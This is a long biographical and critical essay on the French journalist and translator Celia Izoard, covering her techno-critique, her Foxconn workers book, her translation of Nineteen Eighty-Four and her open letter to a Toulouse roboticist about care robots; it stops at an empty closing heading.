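# Celia Izoard: career and work of a French journalist, translator and critic of technology

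## Training, first collective writings and the magazine Z

Celia Izoard (also spelled Célia) is a French journalist, translator and author who trained in philosophy and writes about how digital technology, robots and metal mining affect workers, places and politics. She has written for the magazine Z and for Reporterre, a French environmental news site, and has translated George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Her own books include *Merci de changer de métier* (2020) ("Thank you for changing jobs"), a set of letters to people who automate the world, and *La Ruée minière au XXIe siècle* (2024), an investigation of the mining behind the energy transition. Mainieri (2025), in *Mines to the rescue of the planet?*, introduced her as both a philosopher and a journalist. Many of her readers are activists looking for evidence they can use. Bourboulon, in *Des métaux pour sauver la planète ?*, condensed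 the mining book for Attac France, an association critical of free-market globalisation. Sud Recherche, a union of research staff, cites the book in a contribution on French mining policy. In May 2026, the investigative site Splann announced that she would speak at an evening on extractivism in Saint-Rivoal, Brittany.

Her work belongs to techno-critique, a French current of thought that treats technologies as political choices people can refuse, rather than neutral tools. Its writers often defend the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, as political actors who knew what they were opposing. Extractivism, the subject of that evening in Brittany, is an economy built on large-scale removal of raw materials from the ground, mostly for use elsewhere.

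Techno-critics ask who decided that everyone should carry a phone, and whether people could still decide otherwise. This is easily confused with criticism of how phone networks are misused, which leads to calls for better rules on personal data. Reviewing *L'emprise numérique* ("The digital grip"), a 2012 book by the publisher and essayist Cédric Biagini, Caccamo (2014) notes that Biagini wants to get past denouncing bad uses, because such criticism often rests on the naive idea that tools are neutral. This reasoning is still current. Reviewing the sociologist Juan Sebastián Carbonell's book on artificial intelligence at work, a reviewer for La Vie des idées (2025) argues that AI splits jobs into ever smaller tasks, that nobody has to accept this as fate, and that workers need renewed forms of resistance.

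### Gadgets in place of politics

In *Extraire des métaux pour sauver la planète ?*, a 2024 interview with the left-wing French review Contretemps, Izoard explains how she came to these ideas, beginning with a family history marked by the German Occupation and the persecution of the Jews, and later, more happily, by May 1968. As a teenager she read novels about the Resistance and could not understand where History had gone. Around 2000 she had the impression that a mere succession of technologies had replaced politics: the Walkman and the Macintosh, then the Tatoo (a pager) and the CD, then the mobile phone and the MP3, with flying cars presumably to come next.

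Reading Hannah Arendt and later Guy Debord gave her words for this. Arendt, a German-born political theorist, distinguished political action, which people begin together in public, from the labour and manufacture that keep life going. Debord, a French writer and film-maker, argued in *The Society of the Spectacle* (1967) that commodities and their images had so taken over social life that people watched it instead of living it. Izoard concluded that technology had absorbed politics and that people had become extras in a history of industrial production. She partly agrees with Francis Fukuyama, the American political scientist who announced the "end of history" as the Cold War closed. In her view, history had ended because people were captives of a spectacle in which technical progress replaced events, not because everyone had accepted global capitalism. They therefore missed the coups, bankruptcies,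 famines and revolts then shaking what was still the Third World.

This is too sweeping as history. Tens of thousands of people demonstrated against the World Trade Organization in Seattle in 1999, and Izoard herself lists revolts against neoliberalism among the things Western publics failed to see. It is more convincing as a description of how the period felt to a politically minded young person in a rich country. She was also looking back in 2024, just after publishing a book on mining, which may partly explain the weight she gives to the Third World.

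She also describes something closer to alarm. She and her friends saw surveillance cameras, giant advertising screens and mobile phones fill public space, and they thought they were watching the construction of Orwell's nightmare. It baffled her that nobody wanted such a society, yet nobody did anything about it. It is doubtful that nobody wanted it. Biagini, who moved in the same circles, comes close to the opposite view in a passage that Caccamo quotes, which says that people throw themselves on every innovation and clamour for others to administer their lives, so no autocrat has to force them. On Biagini's view, what needs explaining is why people want such a society, whereas Izoard set out to explain why they stayed silent about it.

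### Why criticism became taboo

Her explanation is an interpretation of two centuries of history. She starts with the extremely violent repression of the Luddites, which she sees as the moment when industrial machines became untouchable. She connects this with the way bourgeois property became sacred in the same period. In the nineteenth century, what she calls the religion of Progress took hold and made it shameful to contest a technology. Within the left, she also sees a cause in Stalinism, which terrorised critics of large-scale industry by treating them as suspected reactionaries.

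Parliament did make frame-breaking a capital offence in 1812, and courts did send Luddites to the gallows. But a law that protects machines as property does not forbid criticism of them, and in the interview Izoard leaves out many of the steps that would connect English courts in the 1810s to the embarrassment of a French leftist in 2000. The Stalinist legacy is a more direct explanation for France, where the Communist Party was a major force on the left for decades. It cannot explain the same reflex on the right, or in countries that never had a large communist party. The belief in Progress applies most widely, but it comes rather close to restating the taboo.

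In the same interview, she recalls that protest movements around 1968 denounced alienation by machines in the factories and the damage that industrial production did to its surroundings. Since many people criticised technology then, the taboo she ran into around 2000 must have been at least partly restored after that period. She proposes that this happened because elites responded to the protests by moving mines and metalworks abroad and leaving them out of the story that rich countries told about themselves.

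In the lines Caccamo quotes, Biagini ties the taboo to the digital economy. He argues that the habit of calling even moderate opponents of technology reactionary belongs to a particular stage of capitalism, in which digital tools let business reach into every part of life. He applies the word "conservative" instead to anyone who refuses to submit technology to political discussion. His account is compatible with the one that traces the stigma to the nineteenth century and Stalinism, but the two suggest different remedies. Historical work might weaken an inherited stigma, but explaining its origins will probably not be enough if it serves present commercial interests. Biagini also calls for a history of industrialisation that takes the movements against machines seriously.

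### The groupe Marcuse, L'Échappée and La Lenteur

Izoard says she worked with the groupe Marcuse and the publishers L'Échappée and La Lenteur to try to find out where the taboo came from.

Biagini and Guillaume Carnino, whom Caccamo describes as libertarian activists (in the French sense, close to anarchism), founded L'Échappée in 2005. Caccamo counts it among the French centres of anarchist and degrowth criticism; degrowth is the deliberate reduction of production and consumption. The collective volume *La Tyrannie technologique* ("The technological tyranny"), which Caccamo credits to Biagini and Carnino, followed in 2007 and began the criticism of digital tools that Biagini later continued alone. The interviewers at Contretemps, who present Izoard's criticism of digital domination as partly a collective effort, refer readers to the same volume when mentioning her work with L'Échappée.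 It belongs to the series *Pour en finir avec* ("To have done with"), which the publisher has continued. CiNii's *Collection pour en finir avec*, a Japanese library listing, includes a 2021 book against the idea of resilience after Fukushima and a 2026 translation of the American writer Nicholas Carr on social networks.

Caccamo's review gives a fair idea of how this circle argued, and how well. Biagini criticises the e-book, the iPad, Facebook, Twitter and Google in turn. He concedes that Facebook helped people to mobilise during the Arab Spring, but points out that television was the leading medium in the Arab world and that some age groups had no access to the internet. He adds that the French Revolution happened without it. Caccamo finds much of this well argued, but she calls the book a synthesis of other people's ideas, with too many examples and too little theory, and says its cutting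 tone could persuade only people on the left who already half agreed. She wonders whether critics should find ways of speaking to enthusiasts for technology. Izoard tried something similar the following year in an open letter to a roboticist.

The groupe Marcuse, whose name recalls the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, collectively signed *La Liberté dans le coma* ("Freedom in a coma"), a book against computerisation, so the signature does not show who wrote which part. According to *Lettre ouverte à Philippe Souères, roboticien (revue Z)* (dzecniv, 2015), a reader's post on the free-software site LinuxFr, Izoard was one of the participants. A brochure of extracts, *La liberté dans le coma* (Groupe Marcuse, 2014), was on the code-sharing platform GitLab by 10 December 2014.

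Matthieu Amiech spent years discussing the book in public, and La Lenteur collected his interviews and talks from 2014 to 2023 in *Peut-on s'opposer à l'informatisation de nos vies ?* ("Can we oppose the computerisation of our lives?"). There, Amiech (2024) considers how far the internet has overturned human society in twenty-five years, what social organisation is emerging as a result, and why people so badly underestimated the political reach and ecological impact of these changes. The last question assumes that people did underestimate them. The ecological part of that assumption can be checked against mines, factories and power stations, the kinds of places Izoard later visited for her reporting.

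### How Z worked

Z's editors called it an itinerant magazine of investigation and social criticism. They built each issue around reporting from a chosen place, and by the eighth they had been to the Tarn, Marseille, Nantes, Amiens, Paris and Thessaloniki. *Critiques en actes. Ce qu'être un média alternatif veut dire* (2010), in which several French alternative outlets explain themselves, holds that such media express their criticism of the mainstream press by making media differently. Z's moving newsroom is a good example, because reporters who settle in a suburb for an issue can cover it without waiting for a riot or a ministerial visit.

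The eighth issue, on Vénissieux, outside Lyon, shows how the team worked once it arrived. Clémence Delarbre described the visit for the news site Rue89Lyon in July 2014, in an article that CCME, a Moroccan public body for citizens abroad, reposted. For the anniversary of the 1983 March for Equality and Against Racism, a small group from Z went to the town one December morning, and in particular to its Minguettes housing estate, where riots in 1981 had led to the march. The reporters wanted to retrace the struggles of the children of immigrants, using archive pictures and long conversations with people who had lived through them.

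Hamana Khira, who was there during the riots, told the reporters that he and his friends were 18 or 20 and already knew they had no future, until they decided together to stand up to the constant identity checks and police insults. His brother Mohamed said that the march would never have existed without the riots. The reporters also covered more recent conditions. A resident called Moncef had counted 56 identity checks since 2002, two of which ended with a beating. The journalists Naïké Desquesnes and Mathieu Brier wrote that many residents' needs regarding food, dress and burial went unmet in the name of a secular Republic. Other subjects included work, the chemical industry and a fund that had supported people facing police and courts since 2007.

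Delarbre liked the issue but remarked that Z had reached the expected conclusion that life in Vénissieux remained hard for Muslims and people of immigrant origin. This is a real weakness of the method. A team that looks for the heirs of a struggle will generally find them, and one man's tally of identity checks, however telling, does not show how common they were across the estate. Such reporting can still recover how people understood their own actions, which police statistics would not show.

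Z appeared every six months, according to dzecniv, and its editors held public meetings after an issue came out. Izoard contributed interviews to the autumn 2015 issue, on the "radiant" technology cities of San Francisco, Bangalore and Toulouse. The editors held or planned meetings for it in a Toulouse bookshop and an occupied church, then in Paris, Brest, Nantes and Grenoble. They also kept a blog on the news site Mediapart, where anyone could read some of the texts. Z published an issue on mining in 2018.

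The LinuxFr post also has some bearing on the taboo. Writing for fellow "geeks", dzecniv warmly recommends Z and urges them to buy it, but adds that its editors are critical without being out-and-out "neo-Luddites" like other groups. Even an admirer defended the magazine against the label, which is the reflex Izoard describes, though a single post proves little about French opinion.

Izoard took up nuclear power before computing, and the interviewers at Contretemps link her remarks on it to an article in Z's first issue of 2012. She told them she was shocked to learn how the industry worked. An accident at a single plant could make a region uninhabitable for centuries, she said, and people had decided to carry on even after this had happened. She added that the authorities had found no better response to the contamination at Chernobyl than to bury the soil, the trees and the houses. She took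 from Svetlana Alexievich's *La Supplication*, a book of testimonies from survivors of the disaster, the idea that industrial society is fascinated by its own power and denies how powerless it is before some of the things it produces.

Defenders of nuclear energy reasonably reply that it has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, even counting Chernobyl. Izoard objects to irreparable damage, and a low average death rate does not address her objection, though it is relevant to what a country should burn instead.

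She says that she studies this denial to legitimize her own incredulity. She is candid about her method, but it is slightly worrying, since a reporter who sets out to justify a feeling may stop checking once she has done so. It did help her notice what official descriptions leave out. She argues that denial is strongest where people most venerate a technology, which is why she turned from reactors to screens. The French once spoke of *électronique*, a word that suggested machines and components. They later adopted *informatique* and then *le numérique*, which suggest only calculation, and lost sight of the objects and the factories that make them.

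## Chinese factory workers and Orwell: her work for Agone

In September 2015, Agone, a radical left-wing house in Marseille, published Izoard's book about Chinese factory workers, *La Machine est ton seigneur et ton maître* ("The machine is your lord and master"). She edited the texts, translated most of them from English and wrote a closing essay. Reviewing the book for a French labour journal, Jobin (2017) noted that it was 109 pages long and about the size of a smartphone.

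### Foxconn and three of its workers

The factories belong to Foxconn, a Taiwanese company founded in 1974 that assembles electronics for competing brands, including Apple, Microsoft, Sony, Amazon and Samsung. Grégoire (2016), in *The damned of electronics*, credits it with half of the electronic equipment sold worldwide. Argia's *My 'Smartphone' leads the poor Chinese poet into the circuits*, a review from the Basque press, puts its workforce at over a million. Some 300,000 of these workers were at Longhua, in Shenzhen, on a site of about three square kilometres with its own dormitories, firefighters and television channel.

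In 2010, about fifteen Foxconn employees aged 17 to 25 attempted suicide, and four survived. After a ninth worker jumped, on 11 May, the sociologist Jenny Chan met other scholars and students to discuss how to prevent more suicides. A week later they joined others in a public appeal to Foxconn, the Chinese government and the official trade union federation. The signatories, quoted in *The Foxconn Suicide Express* (Chan, 2022), argued that young migrants from the countryside no longer considered returning to farming but could not hope to earn enough for a home in the city, so their work lost its meaning. That summer, researchers from mainland China, Taiwan and Hong Kong investigated Foxconn's main sites in nine Chinese cities. According to Florence's (2022) review of *Dying for an iPhone*, that later book by Chan, Mark Selden and Pun Ngai originated in this investigation.

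Izoard's collection is much narrower, presenting three people in texts written in 2013 and 2014. Yang was a student who became a factory worker. Tian Yu, a young woman from a farming family, survived a suicide attempt but was left paralysed. Chan tells her story, in an account she had already published in English in the journal *New Technology, Work and Employment* in 2013. The third is Xu Lizhi, who had hoped for a job connected with books but wrote poems about the assembly line instead. He took his own life in September 2014, aged 24, and within weeks activists had put English translations of his poems online. In one poem, he swallows an iron moon that other people call a screw. In another, he lists the words of his working days, such as workshop, machine, overtime and wages, and says they have trained him to be docile.

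The workers describe twelve-hour day or night shifts, and Argia's reviewer gives a six-day week. Jobin puts the pay at almost 400 euros a month, Argia at up to 500. That is roughly 1.30 to 1.60 euros per hour on site. Chinese law limits overtime to 36 hours a month, which such a schedule would exceed within two weeks, even if meal breaks are not counted as working time. Jobin points out that a farming family of six, like Tian Yu's, might live on less than 300 euros a month. The wage explains why people came, but he says they complained about how Foxconn organised the work, which isolated them and made them compete over speed.

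Terry Gou, Foxconn's founder, denied in May 2010 that he was running a sweatshop, and the company raised basic pay in Shenzhen the following month. Steve Jobs, then head of Apple, defended Foxconn by saying that its suicide rate was lower than the United States'. Any workforce of several hundred thousand people will include some suicides, but a national rate covers the old, the ill and the unemployed, while the Foxconn cases involved young people in work, and most fell within five months.

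According to Jobin, managers also put up nets and tried to make new recruits sign a promise not to kill themselves. The head of the company union, who was also Gou's personal assistant, called suicide "idiotic and irresponsible". A telephone line for depressed workers served mainly to identify and dismiss them. *Workplace Suicide and States of Denial* compares these suicides with those at France Télécom and describes a similar pattern of denying the deaths, blaming individuals and controlling information.

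Jobin concedes that the book reads like a case for the prosecution and that more facts are available online, especially in English or Chinese. Its three witnesses, two of whom attempted suicide, cannot represent a million employees, so the argument about typical conditions depends on the nine-city investigation. The collection does help phone users imagine the work, which was closer to Izoard's purpose. The Montreal publisher Éditions de la rue Dorion issued a new edition in 2022, which Leduc (2023) reviewed for a Quebec socialist journal under the title *La machine est ton seigneur et ton maître*.

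### Why nobody saw the factories

Izoard told Contretemps that she edited the book to confront the denial she had been studying since her work on nuclear power. The title of her closing essay, "Les ombres chinoises de la Silicon Valley", puns on *ombres chinoises*, the French term for shadow theatre, which literally means "Chinese shadows". In the essay, she contrasts the factories with the Google campus that depends on them, at Mountain View, with its free restaurants, gyms open all night and pool of plastic balls for brainstorming.

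She then asks why people in the West ignored these workers for about thirty years. She argues that as research laboratories and campuses multiplied in rich countries, people there came to see their countries as producers of knowledge and information. These countries moved manufacturing abroad and described the technology at the centre of their economies as if it were immaterial. The word "digital" (*numérique*) helped hide that manufacturing. There are now more factories and assembly-line workers than ever, she writes, yet the world's middle classes have never found them so hard to picture. She also draws on *The New Spirit of Capitalism* (1999), in which the sociologists Luc Boltanski and Ève Chiapello argued that managers had absorbed the demands for freedom and creativity that protesters made in 1968. The playful campus fits that account well, but factory workers were left out of the freedom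 and creativity it offered.

In the 2024 interview, Izoard said that Foxconn had made most of what people call digital, from the first Atari consoles to the iPhone. She also cited an estimate by the phone maker Fairphone that a single smartphone needs components from more than a thousand factories. She said Foxconn's name reached the Western media only with the suicides of 2010, but a British newspaper, the *Mail on Sunday*, had reported on the company's iPod workers in 2006. Apple sent auditors to the plant that summer, though few people remembered Foxconn's name afterwards.

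It is less certain how much a word can explain. Nobody thinks of a T-shirt as immaterial, yet shoppers knew very little about garment factories until campaigners went after the brands in the 1990s. Distance, subcontracting and commercial secrecy would hide factories whatever words people used. The vocabulary probably matters more to what people will believe once they have heard the facts. People who think of computing as an industry of ideas can more easily regard Foxconn as an exception. Izoard addresses this well by asking readers to imagine building, on their own territory, all the plants needed to make the screens and computers they use.

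### Robots, and David Noble on who chooses them

The essay also discusses Foxconn's plans for its workers. In 2012, Gou invited the director of Taipei zoo to advise his managers and complained that managing a million animals gave him headaches. He also wanted to replace as many employees as possible with robots. Izoard responds with a warning that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, sent to an American union leader in 1949, that any worker who competes with a slave, human or mechanical, must accept a slave's conditions. Gou's plan went much more slowly than he promised, and Foxconn still employed several hundred thousand people a decade later, but the threat of automation can hold down wages long before any robots are installed.

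The year after the Foxconn book, Agone published *Le Progrès sans le peuple*, her translation of *Progress Without People* (1993) by the historian of technology David Noble. Noble argues that managers choose among several workable machines and often prefer the one that takes control away from skilled workers, so automation does not follow from technical progress alone.

Noble's best-known case is the machine tool. After the Second World War, engineers had two ways of automating it. In record-playback, a machinist made a part by hand while the machine recorded the movements and then repeated them, so the skill stayed on the shop floor. In numerical control, engineers in an office wrote the instructions as numbers, and the machinist mostly loaded and watched the machine. The US Air Force paid for the development of numerical control, and industry largely abandoned record-playback. Noble argues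 that numerical control appealed to managers because it offered them power over production as well as output. Critics can reply that the Air Force had a good technical reason to choose it, since it needed aircraft parts too complex to cut by hand, but this hardly explains why workshops making simple parts adopted it too.

Noble also defends the Luddites. He says they judged machines by how these affected them at the time, and refused to accept present harm in exchange for promised benefits. Wiener's warning is also important to Noble, so Izoard may have come across it while working on him, though the essay appeared first.

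### A fourth French *Nineteen Eighty-Four*

Orwell published *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in 1949. Gallimard published Amélie Audiberti's French translation in 1950, and it remained the only one for 68 years. Gallimard then commissioned a new translation from Josée Kamoun, whom TraduQtiv (2019) introduced at a public interview as the French voice of John Irving and Philip Roth. Izoard's translation came out in Montreal in 2019, again with Éditions de la rue Dorion. Orwell's work had long been out of copyright in Canada but was protected in France until the end of 2020. Gallimard published Philippe Jaworski's version in its prestigious Pléiade collection in October 2020. Agone published Izoard's in France in February 2021, with an afterword by her and Thierry Discepolo, who runs Agone.

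Agone was the latest of several small presses to publish Orwell's other writing, almost all of which they had put into French while Gallimard reprinted *1984*. In the afterword, Discepolo and Izoard accuse Gallimard of selling "the same faulty and expurgated translation" for 68 years, then replacing it with two that were full of needless invented words. The editors of the libertarian review *À contretemps* summarise the charge with relish in their introduction to Garcia's *George Orwell vu depuis 1984*, and call Izoard's translation faithful at last.

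De Béru (2021), in *1984 de George Orwell*, sets the four versions side by side for fellow translators. The main differences are these:

| | Audiberti (1950) | Kamoun (2018) | Izoard (2019) | Jaworski (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspeak | *le novlangue* | *néoparler* | *la novlangue* | *néoparle* |
| Big Brother is watching you | *Big Brother vous regarde* | *Big Brother te regarde* | *Big Brother te regarde* | *Le Grand Frère vous surveille* |
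| the proles | *prolétaires* | *prolos* | *proles* | *prolétos* |
| Narration | past | present | past | past |

Izoard keeps Orwell's past tense, while Kamoun uses the present, which in de Béru's view makes the story sound more spoken. Izoard also keeps most of Audiberti's vocabulary, which is a little surprising after the attack on Audiberti's translation. She changes the gender of *novlangue* to agree with *langue*, and uses the familiar *te* on the poster, as Kamoun did.

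Izoard corrects individual sentences in Audiberti's translation. Where the hero, Winston Smith, wonders whether any living person is on his side, Audiberti has him wonder whether anyone thinks as he does. Izoard restores the original meaning. She is not always literal, however. In the same passage, a torn poster flaps in the wind so that a word appears and vanishes, and she adds that the word stands out in perfect outline.

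The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rosat, who had written a preface for an earlier Agone book on Orwell, gave the most searching reply in En attendant Nadeau's *Numéro 122* (2021). He calls her translation by far the most scrupulous of the four, but sometimes clumsy and lacking in rhythm. He cannot understand why she left "prole" in English, since to a French ear it sounds like a kind of flower or butterfly. The novel's central question is whether these people are the last human beings left, and he would have kept *prolétaires*. He also objects to *psychose administrée* ("administered psychosis") for Orwell's "controlled insanity". The grander phrase loses Orwell's simple idea that rulers who deny reality must keep their own madness in check to stay in power.

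Rosat sides with Izoard against Jaworski on how to translate "Newspeak". Jaworski reasons that Orwell's word belongs to an invented language in which nouns and verbs share one root, and he tries to build French words the same way. Rosat answers that French does not work like this, and that Orwell wanted readers to apply his terms to the real world. Journalists already say *novlangue*, and it is hard to imagine them switching to *néoparle*.

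### Big Brother as Bill Gates

In the afterword, Discepolo and Izoard also suggest that a modern Big Brother might be a capitalist of the digital age, such as Bill Gates. Rosat, writing about comic-strip versions of the novel in the same issue of *En attendant Nadeau*, rejects this. He says that Big Brother has Stalin's moustache and that Stalin still has heirs in Moscow and Beijing. Readers who want a deified industrialist, he says, should turn to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where people worship Henry Ford.

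Izoard explains the reasoning behind her suggestion more clearly in *« 1984 » à l'heure de l'emprise numérique* (2019), an extract from her preface to the Montreal edition. She accepts that Orwell modelled the Party on the Soviet regime, but she thinks he had a wider fear, which she finds in *The Road to Wigan Pier* (1937), his book on the industrial north of England. City dwellers cannot supply their own needs for even a short time, so they depend on large administrations and complex supply chains, which require planning under any regime. Orwell then drew on the American theorist James Burnham's idea that power would pass to the managers, engineers, officials and soldiers who ran the system.

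Izoard admits that much of this did not happen. Orwell expected unregulated capitalism to disappear, but private property now dominates the world, and goods are abundant instead of there being rationing and parades. She argues that industry has nevertheless enclosed daily life in a totalitarian infrastructure, which governments could fully use whenever they chose.

Orwell gives her some support. In a letter of June 1949, which Garcia quotes, he explained that he had set the novel in Britain because totalitarianism could triumph anywhere if nobody fought it. But the danger he named there was a centralised economy, and a private software company is a poor example of one. In *The Road to Wigan Pier* he wrote that people had to accept the machine, if grudgingly, as one accepts a drug, a concession that Izoard's extract omits. Her argument about dependence is stronger than the comparison with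 Gates, although a system that a tyrant could use is very different from the terror Winston lives under.

Some on the left did not want to reclaim Orwell. In *Critique des « Idées » de Thierry Discepolo*, from June of that year, Lacroix-Riz (2019) attacked Discepolo for presenting Orwell as a man of the left and put the word "revolutionary" in scornful quotation marks.

Izoard had feared "Orwell's nightmare" since her twenties, and translating him let her develop that fear into an argument about material life. In the preface she works as both translator and essayist, often revising the existing French when she quotes his other books. She begins with the reconstituted meat in Winston's canteen and moves on to adulterated food, then to the growing scarcity of clean water, forests and unpolluted soil. She blames concrete and "extractivist frenzy", five years before her book on mining. The extract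 ends with the narrator of Orwell's *Coming Up for Air*, who has gone looking for fresh air and found none left.

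## The open letter to a roboticist and Merci de changer de métier

In September 2015, the month the Foxconn book came out, Izoard wrote an open letter to Philippe Souères, a roboticist at LAAS-CNRS, a public research laboratory in Toulouse. His team, Gepetto, studies how people and humanoid robots move. She had interviewed him for Z's issue on San Francisco, Bangalore and Toulouse, and had told him she would answer in writing, which let her listen without interrupting. Z posted the letter on its Mediapart blog on 26 September, and dzecniv copied it to LinuxFr two weeks later. The title, "La liberté du roboticien n'étend pas celle d'autrui à l'infini", plays on the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin's saying that other people's freedom extends one's own to infinity. Izoard doubts that a roboticist's freedom extends anyone else's.

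Souères had told her that he did not feel responsible for the applications of his research. He compared the scientist to an artist and said that restraining him would be like stopping him from drawing. He said his professional ethics meant working until he had a convincing result.

There are decent reasons for this view. Nobody knows in advance how a study of balance will be used, and the same equations may end up in an artificial leg or in a warehouse. One can also argue that parliaments, not laboratories, should decide which uses to allow. Izoard has little faith in this solution. She writes that technologies shape daily life far more than elections do, and that politicians of every party share an enthusiasm for them.

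Izoard begins with the comparison to art, asking whether anyone could separate the music of Billie Holiday or Nina Simone from their anger at the humiliation of Black Americans, and what posterity would have made of a pro-slavery school of music. It is a good joke, but many admired artists worked for tyrants, and Souères could agree that artists have consciences without agreeing that anyone should restrain them. Her argument is stronger when she turns to what roboticists make.

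### Car mechanics and the *valise*

Her main example is the electronics in cars, which she says LAAS researchers helped to design. Most drivers can no longer repair their own car, and even the local mechanic depends on the *valise*, a diagnostic case that engineers have designed for each model. Drivers lose money and independence, and mechanics lose much of the freedom and invention in their work. Izoard argues that automation typically involves engineers capturing a skill, turning it into a routine and enclosing it in a system that an "operator" has only to follow. Souères defends his pleasure in tinkering, yet work like his often takes that pleasure away from other people on a very large scale.

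She also suggests why people put up with losing their skills. They expect machines to do all the work eventually, so each loss looks like a passing stage, and then another follows. This is one of the best observations in the letter, and it applies to office software as much as to robots.

Izoard's argument about cars describes a change that had already happened and is largely right, but it leaves out the benefits to drivers and everyone else. The catalytic converters that European rules effectively imposed on new petrol cars in the early 1990s need electronic control of the fuel mixture, and they have made city air cleaner. Mechanics are also dependent partly because manufacturers kept repair data to themselves, which is why a 2007 European regulation obliges them to share it with independent garages. If a law can give mechanics back some control over the same electronics, the fault lies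 partly with the people who own the information. David Noble, whose book Izoard was about to publish in French, would have accepted this point.

A year later, Souères's colleague Laumond (2016) accepted Izoard's basic point in *La robotique*, though he was not answering her. He agreed that robots make some know-how disappear. He explained that robots had begun to combine moving about with handling objects, so they no longer had to stay on separate tracks as guided warehouse trolleys do. He came to a quite different conclusion from Izoard's, since he wanted strong public research in robotics.

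### Romeo 2 and the home carers

Souères had said that he was interested only in imitating human and animal movement. Izoard believed him but replied that he was at the forefront of some of the decade's largest industrial programmes. He worked on robots for Factories of the Future, a European Commission programme to automate factories. It had a budget of 1.15 billion euros for 2014 to 2020 and funded only partnerships between public laboratories and companies.

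Izoard had come to LAAS because of the Romeo 2 project. Romeo was a humanoid robot about 1.4 metres tall, intended to help older people who were losing their independence. The company behind it, Aldebaran Robotics, was founded in Paris in 2005 and is best known for a much smaller humanoid called Nao. Izoard objected that the public was paying tens of millions of euros for research from which a private firm would take all the profit. Souères cannot defend this project by saying that research is unpredictable, because the application was the reason for it.

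Another researcher at the laboratory told her that Aldebaran could have got just as far without the partnership, since LAAS published all its results. Izoard replied, drawing on Norbert Wiener, that hardly anyone except large companies has the means to exploit such results. She compares this with the open-data policy of Toulouse's metropolitan authority, whose digital chief wanted to publish public transport data that were useless to most residents but very valuable to Google. Her argument is too pessimistic about open research. Gepetto's own Pinocchio, a free software library for calculating how robots move, has users in university laboratories and small companies all over the world, although it is of no use to home carers.

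The letter then turns to those home carers, who in France often earned the minimum wage, then a little over nine euros an hour before deductions. Employers paid only for short visits scattered across the day and did not reimburse travel. Most carers were women, many of them recent immigrants with temporary papers or none, and they worked alone, so they could hardly bargain. Izoard asks Souères to imagine their day once a company has put a "companion" with cameras and sensors in each client's home. She predicts that the carer would spend her time handling updates and breakdowns, and smoothing relations between an old person and a machine. The robot would monitor the carer as well as the client, and its routines would standardise her visits. She also expects that companies would cut the hours of human presence and sell high-tech monitoring instead, and that once this became normal, small providers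 that could not afford it would go under.

She is less careful about what old people want. She says all the old people she knows curse their remote controls and mobile phones, and infers that electronic company would suit them even less than it suits the young. She writes that they would prefer animals, but that retirement homes refuse them. Some homes did accept pets, which were a cheaper way to relieve loneliness than Romeo. A French law of April 2024 gave residents the right to bring their pets unless the home's residents' council objects.

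Izoard thinks there is a larger problem, which would remain even if old people loved their robots. The aim of the research was to put a new electronic object in the home of every old person in every rich country. Making these objects would require more rare-earth mining, plastic and electricity, and would pollute more water, when she already considered existing equipment unsustainable. She also suspects a correlation between the number of machines people build and how fast they wipe out animals. Both have risen, but ecologists blame the decline of wildlife mainly on farming, hunting and fishing, which were already widespread before electronics.

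The strength of the objection about materials depends on how many robots companies sell. A few thousand robots in hospitals would use little material compared with the more than one billion smartphones sold every year. But the industry hoped to sell a robot for every person over eighty, which would require far more.

Souères also had doubts about that market. He told Izoard that promoters of care robots were promising humanoids that could lift an old man after a fall, while his colleagues were struggling to build one that could walk without falling. She accepted that such machines were far off but thought it made little difference. Companies were already selling talking screens on wheels, and the state was creating artificial demand by equipping schools and hospitals, as it had once handed out free Minitel terminals. She wrote that nobody waits for a technology to work before spreading it,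 citing the 58 nuclear reactors France had built without solving the problem of their waste.

### Aldebaran and care robots since 2015

Souères's forecast has so far proved more accurate than Izoard's. Romeo remained a laboratory machine. The Japanese group SoftBank took control of Aldebaran in 2012 and bought out most of the other shareholders in 2015. In 2020 it stopped making Pepper, the company's talking robot on wheels, after producing about 27,000. It sold Aldebaran to a German group in 2022. A Paris court put Aldebaran into liquidation in June 2025, with the loss of about a hundred jobs, and a Chinese company, Maxvision, bought the designs of Nao and Pepper the following month.

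The firm that was going to take all the profits went bankrupt, but that doesn't make the public investment look any better. French taxpayers helped pay for the research, and what was left of the business built on it passed from Japanese to German to Chinese owners. Izoard called the principle indefensible whatever the result. A defender of such partnerships would say that the state shares the risk precisely because most of these companies fail, and that the published research still exists.

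Robots have not become common in home care in France either. *Votre nouveau collègue est un robot* (2016), a study by CEPAG, a Belgian workers' education centre close to the trade unions, supports Izoard's account of the industry's intentions. It describes Zora, a version of Nao that a Flemish company had adapted for people losing their independence. Such machines had not yet spread to home care at the end of 2016, but CEPAG reported that the industry was aiming at that sector in the short term. *Hand to hand with robots* (2023), a CNRS film shot at LAAS about why people build humanoids, was accompanied by the remark that people rarely meet them outside fiction.

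The experience of care homes that tried robots often supported what Izoard said about the staff. In 2018, The New York Times visited a hospital near Paris that used the robot Zora and found a nurse controlling it from a laptop, often out of patients' sight. The anthropologist James Wright studied a Japanese care home that was testing three robots, including Pepper, and found that they made more work. Staff had to move, clean and start them, explain them to the residents and put them away again, and eventually stopped using them.

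Some evidence, however, supports using robots in nursing homes. The health economist Karen Eggleston and two colleagues compared Japanese nursing homes in 2021 and found that those with robots employed more carers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less difficulty keeping staff. Regular nurses in these homes earned less per month, which the economists attributed to a lighter workload. But the robots in their data were often bed sensors and lifting aids. A carer with a bad back has good reason to want a lifting aid, which is very different from a companion robot that talks to her client. Izoard's letter would have been stronger if she had distinguished between the two.

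Her prediction about surveillance came true in a way she did not foresee. Many French home-care companies now make their employees record each arrival and departure with a phone and a badge on the client's wall, partly because the local authorities that fund the care want proof of the hours. This simple technology lets managers track employees' hours to the minute, which gives them much of the control she feared.

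The companion robot may still arrive. Journal du Net's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) lists a March 2026 interview in which Jérôme Monceaux, who helped found Aldebaran, says that the robots of his new company, Enchanted Tools, provide assistance, surveillance and emotional support. The robots roll on a ball instead of walking, which avoids Souères's problem. Language models have also removed the limit that Izoard noted in 2015, when the machines on sale could string together only a few sentences. She was clearly wrong about the speed of the change, but home carers cannot yet tell whether she was right about the rest.

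### Whether engineers should quit

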